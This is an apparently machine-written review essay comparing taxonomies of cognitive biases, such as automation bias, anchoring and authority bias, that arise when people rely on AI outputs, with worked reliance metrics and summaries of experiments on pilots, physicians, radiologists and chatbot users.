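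Dividing biases by task is difficult when a bias affects several tasks. Dimara and colleagues gave each bias one category, but accept that a bias might occur in more than one type of task. They put anchoring under estimation, but a clinician who stays too close to a model's risk estimate may then make the wrong decision about intensive care. A designer who consulted only the decision biases would miss the cause. The catalogue's list of alternative names also treats the Semmelweis reflex, a reluctance to depart from established practice, as the same as or similar to confirmation bias. Yet the main table lists them separately, one under decision and the other under hypothesis assessment.

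### By what the bias does

The review that identified 53 biases in explainable AI, *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* (Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues, 2022), instead distinguishes four relationships between biases and explanations. Biases can affect how developers design explanations, and they can distort the studies that evaluate them. Explanations can also reduce some biases and make others worse.

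Brand (2023), in a summary with the same title, gives examples of each. People tend to expect a conversation when someone explains something, so they prefer interactive tools, which affects how the tools are designed. Participants' personal preferences and background knowledge can distort a user study. Explanations can lower people's inflated expectations of an algorithm before they use it. But analysing an explanation takes effort, and users who avoid that effort may rely on the system too much or too little.

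This catalogue has an advantage over the one for if-then rules, because its entries come from research on explainable AI. It is especially useful for planning a user study, because researchers can check what might distort participants' ratings before treating high ratings as evidence that an explanation works. However, Bertrand and colleagues in many cases prefer the term "explanatory heuristics", because the phenomena can be helpful or neutral. Anyone who wants a list of errors would need to state which normative standard each entry violates and remove the entries that violate none.

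Unlike a task or a trigger, the four relationships depend on the explanation as well as the bias. Suppose a loan officer accepts too many of a model's recommendations. An explanation that reveals an absurd reason for one of them might reduce this overreliance, while a fluent explanation that omits the reason might increase it. Overreliance would then belong under both "reduced by explanations" and "made worse by explanations". To use the category to decide whether to add an explanation, a designer needs to know what kind of explanation the original study tested.

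*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook the Alan Turing Institute published mainly for British civil servants, focuses more on the direction of the error. It pairs decision-automation bias with automation-distrust bias. People with the first defer to a system because they believe it is objective or superior to humans. People with the second disregard its useful contributions because they are sceptical of AI or put too much weight on common sense and human expertise. Leslie and colleagues describe this as a loose classification of the biases that arise when people use a deployed system.

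They divide decision-automation bias further into overreliance and overcompliance. They use "overreliance" to mean becoming complacent and missing a system's faults, which is narrower than accepting wrong output for any reason. Overcompliance corresponds to errors of commission.

A case study illustrates each entry. In the overreliance case, an AI system that helps pathologists look for tumours in tissue images wrongly treats fat as a sign that there is no tumour. Several clinicians accept its confident negative results even when the images contain some evidence of a tumour. In the overcompliance case, a system screens patients for Alzheimer's disease by analysing their speech. Its developers trained it mainly on speakers from one region, so it produces false alarms elsewhere. Doctors abandon their own correct assessments in favour of its predictions, even though the patients have done well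 on tests of memory and concentration.

The boundary between these two entries is unclear. The pathologists made an error of omission if they missed a tumour because the system had not detected it. They also made an error of commission, because they accepted a definite result despite contrary evidence on the slide. A hospital that counted its incidents this way would need a rule for assigning such a case to one category.

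The workbook's example of automation distrust is doctors who reject a system's high-probability diagnoses of very early breast cancer when they cannot confirm the cancer themselves. This shows under-reliance only if the system was right about those patients, and the case study does not establish how often it was. Doctors who ask for more evidence after an opaque prediction may be acting sensibly. The cases in this workbook series are based on public-sector uses but do not refer to specific projects, so they are teaching examples and cannot show how common either bias is.

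The choice of remedy depends heavily on the direction of the bias. In the tumour case, the project team trains clinicians to keep questioning the system's output. In the breast cancer case, the team teaches doctors how the system works and what its developers did to make it reliable. Swapping the two courses could make both problems worse. A trainer using a catalogue that contained only automation bias would have no reason to check for the opposite error first.

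### By the supposed cause

Vakali and Tantalaki (2024), in *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases*, sort biases by the heuristics that might produce them, an approach that Dimara's and Gulati's teams avoided. They use Tversky and Kahneman's original three heuristics and the affect heuristic, which means judging options by one's emotional reaction to them. They connect these heuristics to harmful actions in the development and use of AI, and to seven kinds of computational bias. For example, developers may choose the data set that is easiest to obtain, which Vakali and Tantalaki attribute to the availability heuristic. The resulting model may work poorly for groups that are scarce in the data.

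Most of this concerns people who build systems, but some of it applies to people who read the output. Vakali and Tantalaki classify automation bias as a form of anchoring, in which a user starts from the system's answer and adjusts it too little. They also mention automation bias in their definition of deployment bias, which arises when people use a model for something other than its intended purpose. They therefore link automation bias to both a human heuristic and a fault of the whole system. Confirmation bias also appears twice, since they attribute it to both anchoring and affect.

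Classifying biases by cause means making claims that could be false. If automation bias is only a form of anchoring, an answer should influence readers equally whatever its source. Anchors can work even when they are plainly irrelevant. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, participants spun a wheel of fortune and then estimated how many African countries belonged to the United Nations, and their estimates tended to stay close to the number on the wheel. If automation bias exists in the narrow sense, the same answer should have more influence when readers think a machine produced it. Both effects could occur together, but researchers should test whether one is a form of the other before classifying it that way.

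Anchoring also explains errors of omission poorly. A nurse who stops visiting patients because the monitor is silent has no number to adjust from. One could treat silence as an anchor on the belief that all is well, but that would make "anchoring" nearly as vague as the heuristics Gigerenzer complained about. Vakali and Tantalaki present their scheme as preliminary and say they plan to test it experimentally.

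A broader division separates human biases from computational biases and from systemic ones, which arise from institutions and society. Vakali and Tantalaki cite a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication that compares bias to an iceberg, in which computational biases are the visible tip and human and systemic biases have received too little study. This division helps an organisation see that correcting its data will not correct its staff's biases. A catalogue of readers' errors still has to divide the human biases further.

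Human and machine bias can be hard to separate in an individual case. *Beyond Isolation* (2025) argues that researchers should study how the two influence each other, and gives the example of heart disease, which doctors have historically underdiagnosed in women. A model trained on their records can make the same mistake. Suppose it underestimates a woman's risk and her doctor agrees. The doctor may have deferred to the model (automation bias), or may have accepted its prediction because it matched the doctor's own mistaken expectation (confirmation bias). An incident report that recorded only the prediction and the diagnosis would not show which bias was involved, or whether the doctor would have made the same diagnosis alone.

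### Three biases in six catalogues

The table shows where each catalogue puts automation bias, authority bias and anchoring. "Would" marks a placement that the catalogue's builders do not state but that follows from their principle.

| Catalogue | Principle of division | Automation bias | Authority bias | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kliegr and colleagues | Property of the rule on the screen | No entry | No entry | No entry; the primacy effect is closest |
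| Gulati and colleagues | Stage of the decision | No entry | No entry | Presentation |
| Dimara and colleagues | Task in the experiment | Decision | Decision | Estimation |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Relationship to explanations | Would come under "made worse" when an explanation increases overreliance | Would come under "made worse" if an explanation's official look increased it | Would depend on whether the explanation strengthened or weakened the anchor |
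| Leslie and colleagues | Direction of the error | Decision-automation bias | Would come under decision-automation bias when the signs of authority favour the system | Would fall on either side |
| Vakali and Tantalaki | Supposed heuristic | Anchoring, and again within deployment bias | Would depend on its supposed cause | Anchoring and adjustment |

Dimara and colleagues' catalogue for visualisation puts automation bias and authority bias in the same category because both affected people's choices in the experiments they selected, but they are different errors. A designer might reduce automation bias by changing how a display identifies the machine as the source, and authority bias by removing an official seal or a confident tone that had nothing to do with accuracy. A designer choosing between these changes will get more help from a division by trigger than from one by task.

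Anchoring is harder to place than the other two biases because it can lead people to give a model too much weight or too little, depending on whether the anchor is the model's estimate or their own. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 70 per cent when the available evidence supports 40 per cent. A clinician who anchors on the model's estimate and settles on 65 has deferred too much. If the evidence does support 70 per cent, a clinician who first guessed 30 and moves only to 40 has given the model too little weight. The advice to write down an estimate before looking at the model's would help in the first case but might contribute to the error in the second.

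There are other ways to divide biases. A taxonomy for programmers who use language models has fifteen categories, and some researchers group biases statistically, by whether the same people tend to show them. Someone building a taxonomy can also combine several principles. In the method of Nickerson and colleagues, the trigger, the task and the direction of the error can each be a dimension. An entry for anchoring could then record that the trigger is a number the clinician has already seen, the task is estimating risk, and the error can go either way. The builder can leave the cause blank until somebody has tested it.

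Adding dimensions does not remove every overlap. If anchoring affects both the estimate and the decision about intensive care, its entry would have two characteristics in the task dimension, but the definition of a taxonomy allows only one per dimension. The builder could add a characteristic for biases that affect both tasks, or split the entry in two. Splitting makes sense if the remedies differ. If writing down an independent estimate would prevent both errors, a single entry will be easier for clinicians to use.

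## Turning a bias name into a testable entry

To make a bias recognisable in a particular reader, a catalogue entry needs five parts besides the bias's name and category. The trigger is the feature of the output or the situation that sets off the error. The predicted judgment is what the reader will then conclude or do, in terms an observer can record. The normative standard defines the correct judgment. The rival explanation is the most plausible reason an unbiased reader might behave the same way. The test is an experiment that would come out differently if the rival explanation were true.

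An entry with no predicted judgment will fit almost any behaviour, which was Gigerenzer's complaint about "representativeness". An entry with no rival explanation will lead people to see bias in every lawyer who is short of time. Here are automation bias and authority bias with all five parts:

| Part | Automation bias | Authority bias |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The reader believes a machine produced the output, and has other information to compare it with | The output has a sign of authority, such as a seal or a confident tone, that has no bearing on its truth |
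| Predicted judgment | The reader accepts a wrong output more often than if a person had produced it, and consults the other information less | The reader accepts a wrong output more often than the same output without the sign, whoever produced it |
| Normative standard | The source should affect acceptance only as far as machines and people differ in accuracy on the task | The sign should affect acceptance only as far as it predicts accuracy on the task |
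| Rival explanation | The reader has good reason to think the machine more accurate, or has no time to check | In the reader's experience, outputs with this sign have usually been better |
| Test | Label the same outputs as a machine's or a person's, tell readers that both sources are equally accurate, and record what they accept and what they check | Keep the source and content the same, add or remove the sign, and record what readers accept |

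### Telling the two biases apart

Suppose researchers give 400 lawyers a trial summary that contains an invented witness, along with the transcript. Half the lawyers learn that ChatGPT wrote the summary, and half that a junior colleague did. In each half, some see it laid out like a court document and others see plain text. These invented figures are the percentages of lawyers who would accept the witness if only one of the biases were at work:

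| Version of the summary | Automation bias only | Authority bias only |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, court layout | 60 | 60 |
| ChatGPT, plain text | 60 | 40 |
| Colleague, court layout | 40 | 60 |
| Colleague, plain text | 40 | 40 |

Aarons was in the situation in the top row, where both biases predict the same behaviour. The other rows make it possible to distinguish the two. If both biases are present, the ChatGPT label and the court layout will each raise acceptance. If the layout matters only when ChatGPT is the supposed author, the authority bias entry is wrong as written, because it predicts an effect regardless of who produced the summary.

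Automation bias also involves neglecting other information, so the researchers should record who opens the transcript. If lawyers open it equally often under both labels but still accept more under the ChatGPT label, they are giving the machine extra weight without neglecting the transcript.

The two entries could also overlap, because some people may treat "an AI wrote this" as a sign of authority. The simplest solution is to count effects of who or what produced the output as automation bias, and effects of the output's appearance as authority bias.

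### Counting what a user accepts

Once an experiment has run, its results have to be scored. Suppose a user sees 100 outputs, of which 80 are right:

| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| User rejects | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A high overreliance rate can accompany a good result, even though it suggests that the user trusts the machine far too much. Here the overreliance rate is 14/20, or 70 per cent, and the under-reliance rate is 4/80, or 5 per cent. Suppose the user works out their own answer whenever they reject an output, and is right 60 per cent of the time regardless of the machine's answer. They will get about six of the ten rejected cases right. Added to the 76 correct outputs they accepted, that gives the pair a score of about 82. The user would score 80 by accepting everything and 60 by working alone.

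That score depends on what "reject" means. Here, a user who rejects an output works out an answer from scratch, and may still reach the machine's answer. If rejecting an output means giving a different answer, and each question has only one right answer, all four rejections of right outputs become errors. The pair then scores 76 plus 60 per cent of 6, or 79.6, slightly worse than accepting everything.

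The overall acceptance rate is even less informative. A user who accepts 90 of these outputs could score 86 by rejecting only wrong ones, or 76 by rejecting only right ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which a machine is right two-thirds of the time and people accept two-thirds of its recommendations. The joint accuracy of the people and the machine could be anything from 33.3 to 100 per cent.

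*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reliance loss, which comes from accepting too many or too few outputs, from discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the wrong ones. In the example, a user who rejected exactly the 20 wrong outputs would score 80 + 12 = 92, and one who accepted 90 but chose them perfectly would score 86. So of the ten points the user loses, six come from accepting too many outputs and four from choosing badly which to accept. The paper's own calculation is stricter. It defines reliance only for cases where the person and the machine disagree, and compares the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

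They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The pairs did better than either the people or the system alone. People accepted more advice than was optimal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so telling these people to trust the system less would have addressed the smaller problem.

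### The answer before the advice

The reliance table also leaves out what the user thought before seeing the output. In a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that ten scored only whether people ended up following right and wrong advice. Another ten used measures that also take account of the person's initial answer. These measures distinguish four outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* defines as follows:

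| Initial answer | Advice | User keeps initial answer | User switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

"Over-reliance" is narrower here than in the rest of the literature because it covers only people who gave up a right answer. Suppose the user in the example began with the right answer in 12 of the 20 cases where the machine was wrong. Between 6 and 12 of the 14 wrong outputs they accepted could then count as over-reliance. In the other 8 cases the user was already wrong, and if their answer matched the machine's, nobody can tell whether they relied on it.

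Of the 22 experiments, 20 asked participants for their own answer before showing the advice. This gives researchers the data they need but may change the behaviour they want to measure. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which asking people for their own prediction first made them rely less on AI. Such experiments may therefore underestimate how much people defer to a machine when they see its answer straight away, as they usually do.

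For numerical estimates, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. The clinician who moved only from 30 per cent to 40 when the model's estimate was 70 has a weight of advice of 10/40, or 0.25. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that none of these measures suits a long conversation with a chatbot, because a user may accept one sentence, reject the next and rewrite a third. They suggest measuring how much of the machine's text remains in the final draft, and planting errors to see whether users catch them.

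### When deferring is rational

A user should accept an output when, given the cues available at the time, it is more likely to be right than their own answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this "strategy-graded" reliance, as opposed to "outcome-graded" reliance, which counts every accepted error against the user. In one of the paper's examples, a person is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI system 99.999 per cent. If the person is unsure and accepts the system's answer, they have chosen sensibly even if that answer turns out to be wrong. In another example, two loan applications are identical and the system gives the same advice on both, but only one borrower repays. Outcome-graded scoring would require the bank to follow the advice in one case and reject it in the other, although nothing distinguished them beforehand.

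The user with 70 per cent overreliance may have followed this rule perfectly. Of the 90 outputs they accepted, 76 (84 per cent) were right, which is better than their own accuracy of 60 per cent. Only four of the ten they rejected were right, which is worse. If nothing visible distinguished the 14 accepted errors from the 76 right answers, the user made no mistake in applying the rule. But if ten of the 14 contained an impossible date, the user missed a cue and made an error of judgment. An entry therefore has to specify what readers could have noticed.

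The opposite mismatch can also occur, when someone relies on a system perfectly but still gets many answers wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the hypothetical example of Avery and Blake, who always accept an AI system's answer when it is right and work out their own when it is wrong. The system is right only 10 per cent of the time. Avery, who is right 80 per cent of the time alone, scores 10 + 72 = 82 per cent, while Blake, who is right 50 per cent of the time alone, scores 10 + 45 = 55 per cent.

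The available cues can include the system's record, the features of the case and the recommendation itself. Experienced photographers override automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there. A doctor who knows that a system rarely raises false alarms can accept its positive results and examine the negative ones more closely.

To apply the rule, people must also know how accurate they are, and Ma and colleagues cite evidence that self-confidence is a poor guide to this. They also criticise telling people to doubt a system whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, because the person may be even less likely to be right. To estimate each person's chance of being right, they approximated how that person made decisions with a set of rules, let the person correct the rules, and then applied them to similar cases with known answers. This worked when people used a few facts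 about somebody to predict whether they earned more than $50,000, but it would be much harder to do for a lawyer reading a trial summary.

### Matched pairs and the value of a citation

A matched-pair test varies one cue and holds the correctness of the output fixed. To test the effect of citations, an experimenter could make two copies of an answer, add citations to one, and give each reader only one copy. Both copies are equally correct, so any systematic difference between the two groups' judgments comes from the citations.

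Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran an experiment close to this. They had 303 people each put ten questions to a website that used ChatGPT, and randomly assigned them to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. Some saw relevant citations, and others saw links taken at random from other people's questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations increased trust more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, so most of the time they were probably responding just to the presence of a citation.

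The website added the citations after ChatGPT had written the answer, so they could not have made it more accurate. But the pairs were not exactly matched, because participants asked their own questions and saw different answers. Ding and colleagues also measured trust on a scale of 1 to 10, and people who gave an answer a higher rating would not necessarily have acted on it.

Nor does the increase in trust prove that participants were biased. They did not know how the website chose its citations, and in their experience answers with citations may have been more accurate. A shift towards such answers is an error only so far as it exceeds what citations predict:

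excess shift = (confidence with citations − confidence without) − (accuracy with citations − accuracy without)

Suppose that among the answers people normally see, 85 per cent of those with citations are right, compared with 75 per cent of those without. If readers' average confidence rises from 70 to 90 per cent when they see citations, 10 points of the increase are warranted and the other 10 are excess. To find the warranted part, researchers can check the accuracy of a sample of ordinary answers or let participants practise on answers where citations predict accuracy by a known amount.

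Acceptance rates are harder to interpret than confidence. A reader who is right 80 per cent of the time should reject every answer that is 75 per cent likely to be right and accept every answer that is 85 per cent likely to be right. A ten-point difference in accuracy can therefore justify raising acceptance from zero to 100 per cent. But confidence is an imperfect guide to action. Guo and colleagues discuss an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people estimated the probability that a defendant would be rearrested and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. The two did not correspond consistently, so it is safest to collect both.

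### Why an entry needs a date

The right amount of deference depends on how reliable the machine is, which can change with each new model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would be right on a single try and how often on all of 16 tries, four for each variant in a group.

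| Model | Right on a single try (%) | Right on all 16 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2 | 63.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 85.7 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7 | 18.6 |

People working without tools got 90.8 per cent of the original questions in these groups right. On these figures, a typical person should have preferred their own answer to Fable 5.1's but should accept Fable 5.2's. If an experiment classed deference to Fable 5.1 as an error, it would be wrong to apply that finding to Fable 5.2. The comparison is rough and favours the humans, because the researchers kept questions that people found easy and that at least one model had got wrong.

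An entry should record the model version, its settings and the task along with the date, because the accuracy of a single version can vary. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right on 91.7 per cent of single tries at its highest reasoning setting and 79.3 per cent at a low one. Accuracy also varies by task. Models were least accurate on questions about images, while people did best on those and worst on logic and arithmetic.

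Someone weighing one answer needs to know the model's single-try accuracy, but someone who wants to stop checking a whole series of answers needs to know its consistent accuracy. Asking the same question again is also a weak check, because across the models, roughly half the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

A better model can make the overreliance rate look worse. Suppose a model improves from 80 right answers in 100 to 95. If a user accepted 14 of the 20 earlier errors and now accepts all five, the overreliance rate rises from 70 to 100 per cent, even though the user accepts fewer errors. This could realistically happen because, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue, the errors of more capable systems are harder to detect.

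An old experiment can still be useful if its report gives participants' confidence with and without the cue. Researchers can then recalculate the warranted shift for a new model without recruiting anyone. They will eventually need new participants, though, since people's responses may change as they gain experience with AI.

### How researchers detect biases in practice

Few researchers have focused on measuring biases. Of the 127 papers in the review by Boonprakong and colleagues, 18 proposed ways to detect or quantify a bias, and only four of those concerned human–AI interaction. By comparison, 38 investigated the effects of biases and 39 tried to reduce them.

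In some of the 18 papers, researchers inferred bias from what people did on screen. Wall and colleagues trained statistical models to recognise biased patterns in how people explored a scatterplot, and Echterhoff and colleagues used machine learning to detect anchoring in sequences of decisions. Rastogi and colleagues built a Bayesian model of decisions made with AI, in which anchoring and confirmation bias appear as unusually high values of certain weights. Other researchers used sensors: Harris tracked eye movements to study the bandwagon effect (following what others think), and an earlier study by Boonprakong's team used near-infrared light to measure brain activity while people read different opinions.

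These methods can pick up behaviour that people would not report, but they supply only some of the parts of an entry. An eye tracker can show that a lawyer barely looked at the transcript, but not whether they trusted the machine or were short of time. Some measures also lack a normative standard. Boonprakong and colleagues describe one that calculates overconfidence as the difference between how accurate people expect a model to be and how confident they are in themselves. Someone who is more confident in themselves than in the model may be right, so the measure needs to include the actual accuracy of both the person and the model.

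Boonprakong and colleagues found that most tools for measuring bias work only for a particular bias or setting, and suggested developing general ones that measure any departure from rational judgment. Such a tool could help find errors, but it would still need a standard for each task, and it could not show a designer what to change.

They also found that most studies were run in controlled settings, where people may behave differently from a lawyer with a deadline, and that few considered more than one bias at a time. The second gap is especially serious for a catalogue. If a study gives every summary a court layout and varies only the ChatGPT label, it cannot show whether the layout also affects readers, or whether the label would have the same effect on plain text.

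## Testing entries on deference to machines

Most experiments cited as evidence of automation bias do not vary the supposed source of the advice. The experimenters give everyone advice from a machine, make some of it wrong, and count how many people follow the wrong advice. This measures overreliance, which could also come from haste or a sound belief that the machine is usually right.

### Gauges that never failed

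*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an early experiment comparing people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computerised aid. The 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and four gauges. For half of them, the aid also announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were, so there was no doubt about what they should have done. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

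Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with an automated aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the instruments contradicted every one.

Overtrust cannot explain this, because the students relied heavily on the aid while underrating it. Skitka reports that they guessed, on average, that it announced 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its instructions were right. The true figure for both was 94 per cent.

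Relying on the aid was also not obviously a mistake overall. Students without it did better on the events that the aid got wrong, but across all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. If every event mattered equally, a student who also had to manage a joystick could sensibly let the aid monitor the gauges. In a real cockpit, however, one mishandled engine fire would outweigh many correct button presses. The students with the aid did neglect other information, as the entry predicts, but the experiment does not show that they did so because the prompts came from a machine, since no group received the same prompts from a human co-pilot.

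Professional pilots have made similar errors. In simulated flights described in Aviation Today, almost all the pilots shut down an engine after a false engine-fire alert. The same pilots later said in a questionnaire that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who described their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Asking people how they use automation is therefore a poor way to test this entry.

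### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers have since run comparable tests on doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half the recommendations contained errors, the loss on the affected cases was probably nearer 28 points.

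The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of the gap is harm done by bad advice. If physicians alone would have scored 85 per cent, the planted errors lowered their scores by nearly 12 points before adjustment. If they would have scored 75, the errors lowered their scores by less than 2 points, and the rest of the gap came from help that the other group received.

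The same problem affects some figures for radiologists that *Augmentation or erosion?* takes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

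| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right (%) | Rated correctly when it was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

As a rough model, suppose that a reader either copies or ignores each suggestion, regardless of whether it is right, and that the two sets of images are equally hard. The difference between the columns is then the share of suggestions the reader copied, about 60 per cent for inexperienced readers and 37 per cent for very experienced ones. When they ignored the suggestion, inexperienced readers would have been right about 49 per cent of the time (19.8 ÷ 40.1) and very experienced ones 72 per cent (45.5 ÷ 63.2).

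The suggestions were right for 38 of the 50 images, or 76 per cent. Under this model, the inexperienced readers would have scored higher by copying more, even though they have by far the worst figure in the table. The model is crude, since real readers surely copied more on images they found difficult, but it shows that accuracy can fall sharply even when readers defer too little.

Either automation bias or anchoring could explain why the readers followed wrong suggestions. To separate the two, researchers could tell some readers that the category came from a colleague and others that a computer had drawn it at random, much like Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. If a random category influenced readers as much as the product's did, anchoring would be enough to explain the effect.

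Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that measured their baseline accuracy without AI support. Correct AI support raised the chance of an accurate decision by a factor of ten, and incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

How often people adopt a machine's errors in practice depends on how often the machine is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without a real model. Of the 5,264 predictions they saw, 120 were wrong. With the model's help, pathologists corrected a wrong diagnosis in 477 readings and abandoned a right one in 32. The researchers counted 12 of those 32 as strictly adopting the model's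 error. Corrections were about fifteen times as common as losses, but that doesn't show that the pathologists were good at resisting errors, because 12 is a tenth of the wrong predictions, and in some of the 120 cases they would have been wrong without the model.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, in which researchers looked for deference in ordinary consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians whose patients had used PreA from those of other physicians. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's content. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but a physician who accepted a few wrong suggestions among many ordinary ones would be hard to detect this way.

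### A chatbot with instructions to fail

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) avoided the problem of a missing baseline by including people who had no machine to consult. Each participant answered seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions from the researchers. For each puzzle, it randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

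The first experiment had 359 participants. A later one, with 450, offered some of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These are the percentages of puzzles that participants solved:

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Later experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
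| Later experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny.

The 79.8 per cent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people are tempted to give anyway, and participants without it got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure. Participants consulted the chatbot on only 53 per cent of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer. If its availability made no difference on the others, accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where they consulted it.

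These people may not have been unreasonable, since they had no way of knowing that somebody had told ChatGPT to fail half the time. Even so, people with access to it solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles on average, slightly more than people without it. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, and that deferring to a statistically superior system may be the best policy in many domains.

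The later experiment is a stronger test, because participants who received feedback could discover that the chatbot was unreliable. They rejected 42.3 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without reward or feedback, and they followed right answers slightly more often. The effect shrank considerably, but participants still followed most of the wrong answers for which they consulted the chatbot. It was right only about half the time, whereas people with the same reward solved 64.2 per cent of puzzles without it.

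This is fairly good evidence that some excess deference remains after people experience a machine's real accuracy. However, nobody told participants the actual rate, and seven puzzles gave them little chance to estimate it. The reward and the feedback also came together, so the experiment cannot show which helped.

In the first experiment, access to the chatbot also raised confidence more than it raised accuracy. People without it were 65.3 per cent confident in their answers and 45.8 per cent accurate, a gap of about 20 points. People with it were 77.0 per cent confident and about 51 per cent accurate, a gap of about 26. This is close to overtrust but not quite the same, because people were asked about their own answers rather than the chatbot's reliability.

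A catalogue builder also has to decide whether cognitive surrender needs its own entry. Shaw and Nave distinguish it from automation bias, which they link to specific errors in responding to automated tools. They describe surrender as a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating. But they measure it by counting the wrong answers people followed, which is the usual measure of overreliance, so a participant who thought hard and found the explanation convincing would also count as having surrendered. Until somebody measures deliberation itself, it is safer to list "cognitive surrender" as another name for overreliance. It can't be listed as automation bias in the narrow sense either, because no participants received the same answers from a person.

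### Task, interface and accountability

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability. One of its examples is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in the United States.

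Participants checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some had to correct any figure they flagged as wrong, and they accepted more wrong figures than the others did. The extra work evidently discouraged them from finding errors. The entry for automation bias lists this as a rival explanation, so the finding is not evidence for the bias itself. People might well avoid the same work when checking a human clerk's typing. The finding is most useful to interface designers, who can make rejecting an output as easy as accepting it.

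Beck and colleagues had also surveyed participants' attitudes to AI, a week before the task so that the survey would not influence it. These attitudes predicted performance better than age or any other demographic factor. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. This is more direct evidence that people accepted figures because a machine produced them, although people who like automation may differ from sceptics in other ways.

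A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. The reward in Shaw and Nave's experiment came with feedback, so the feedback rather than the reward may have made people more careful. The tasks were too different for the comparison to settle this.

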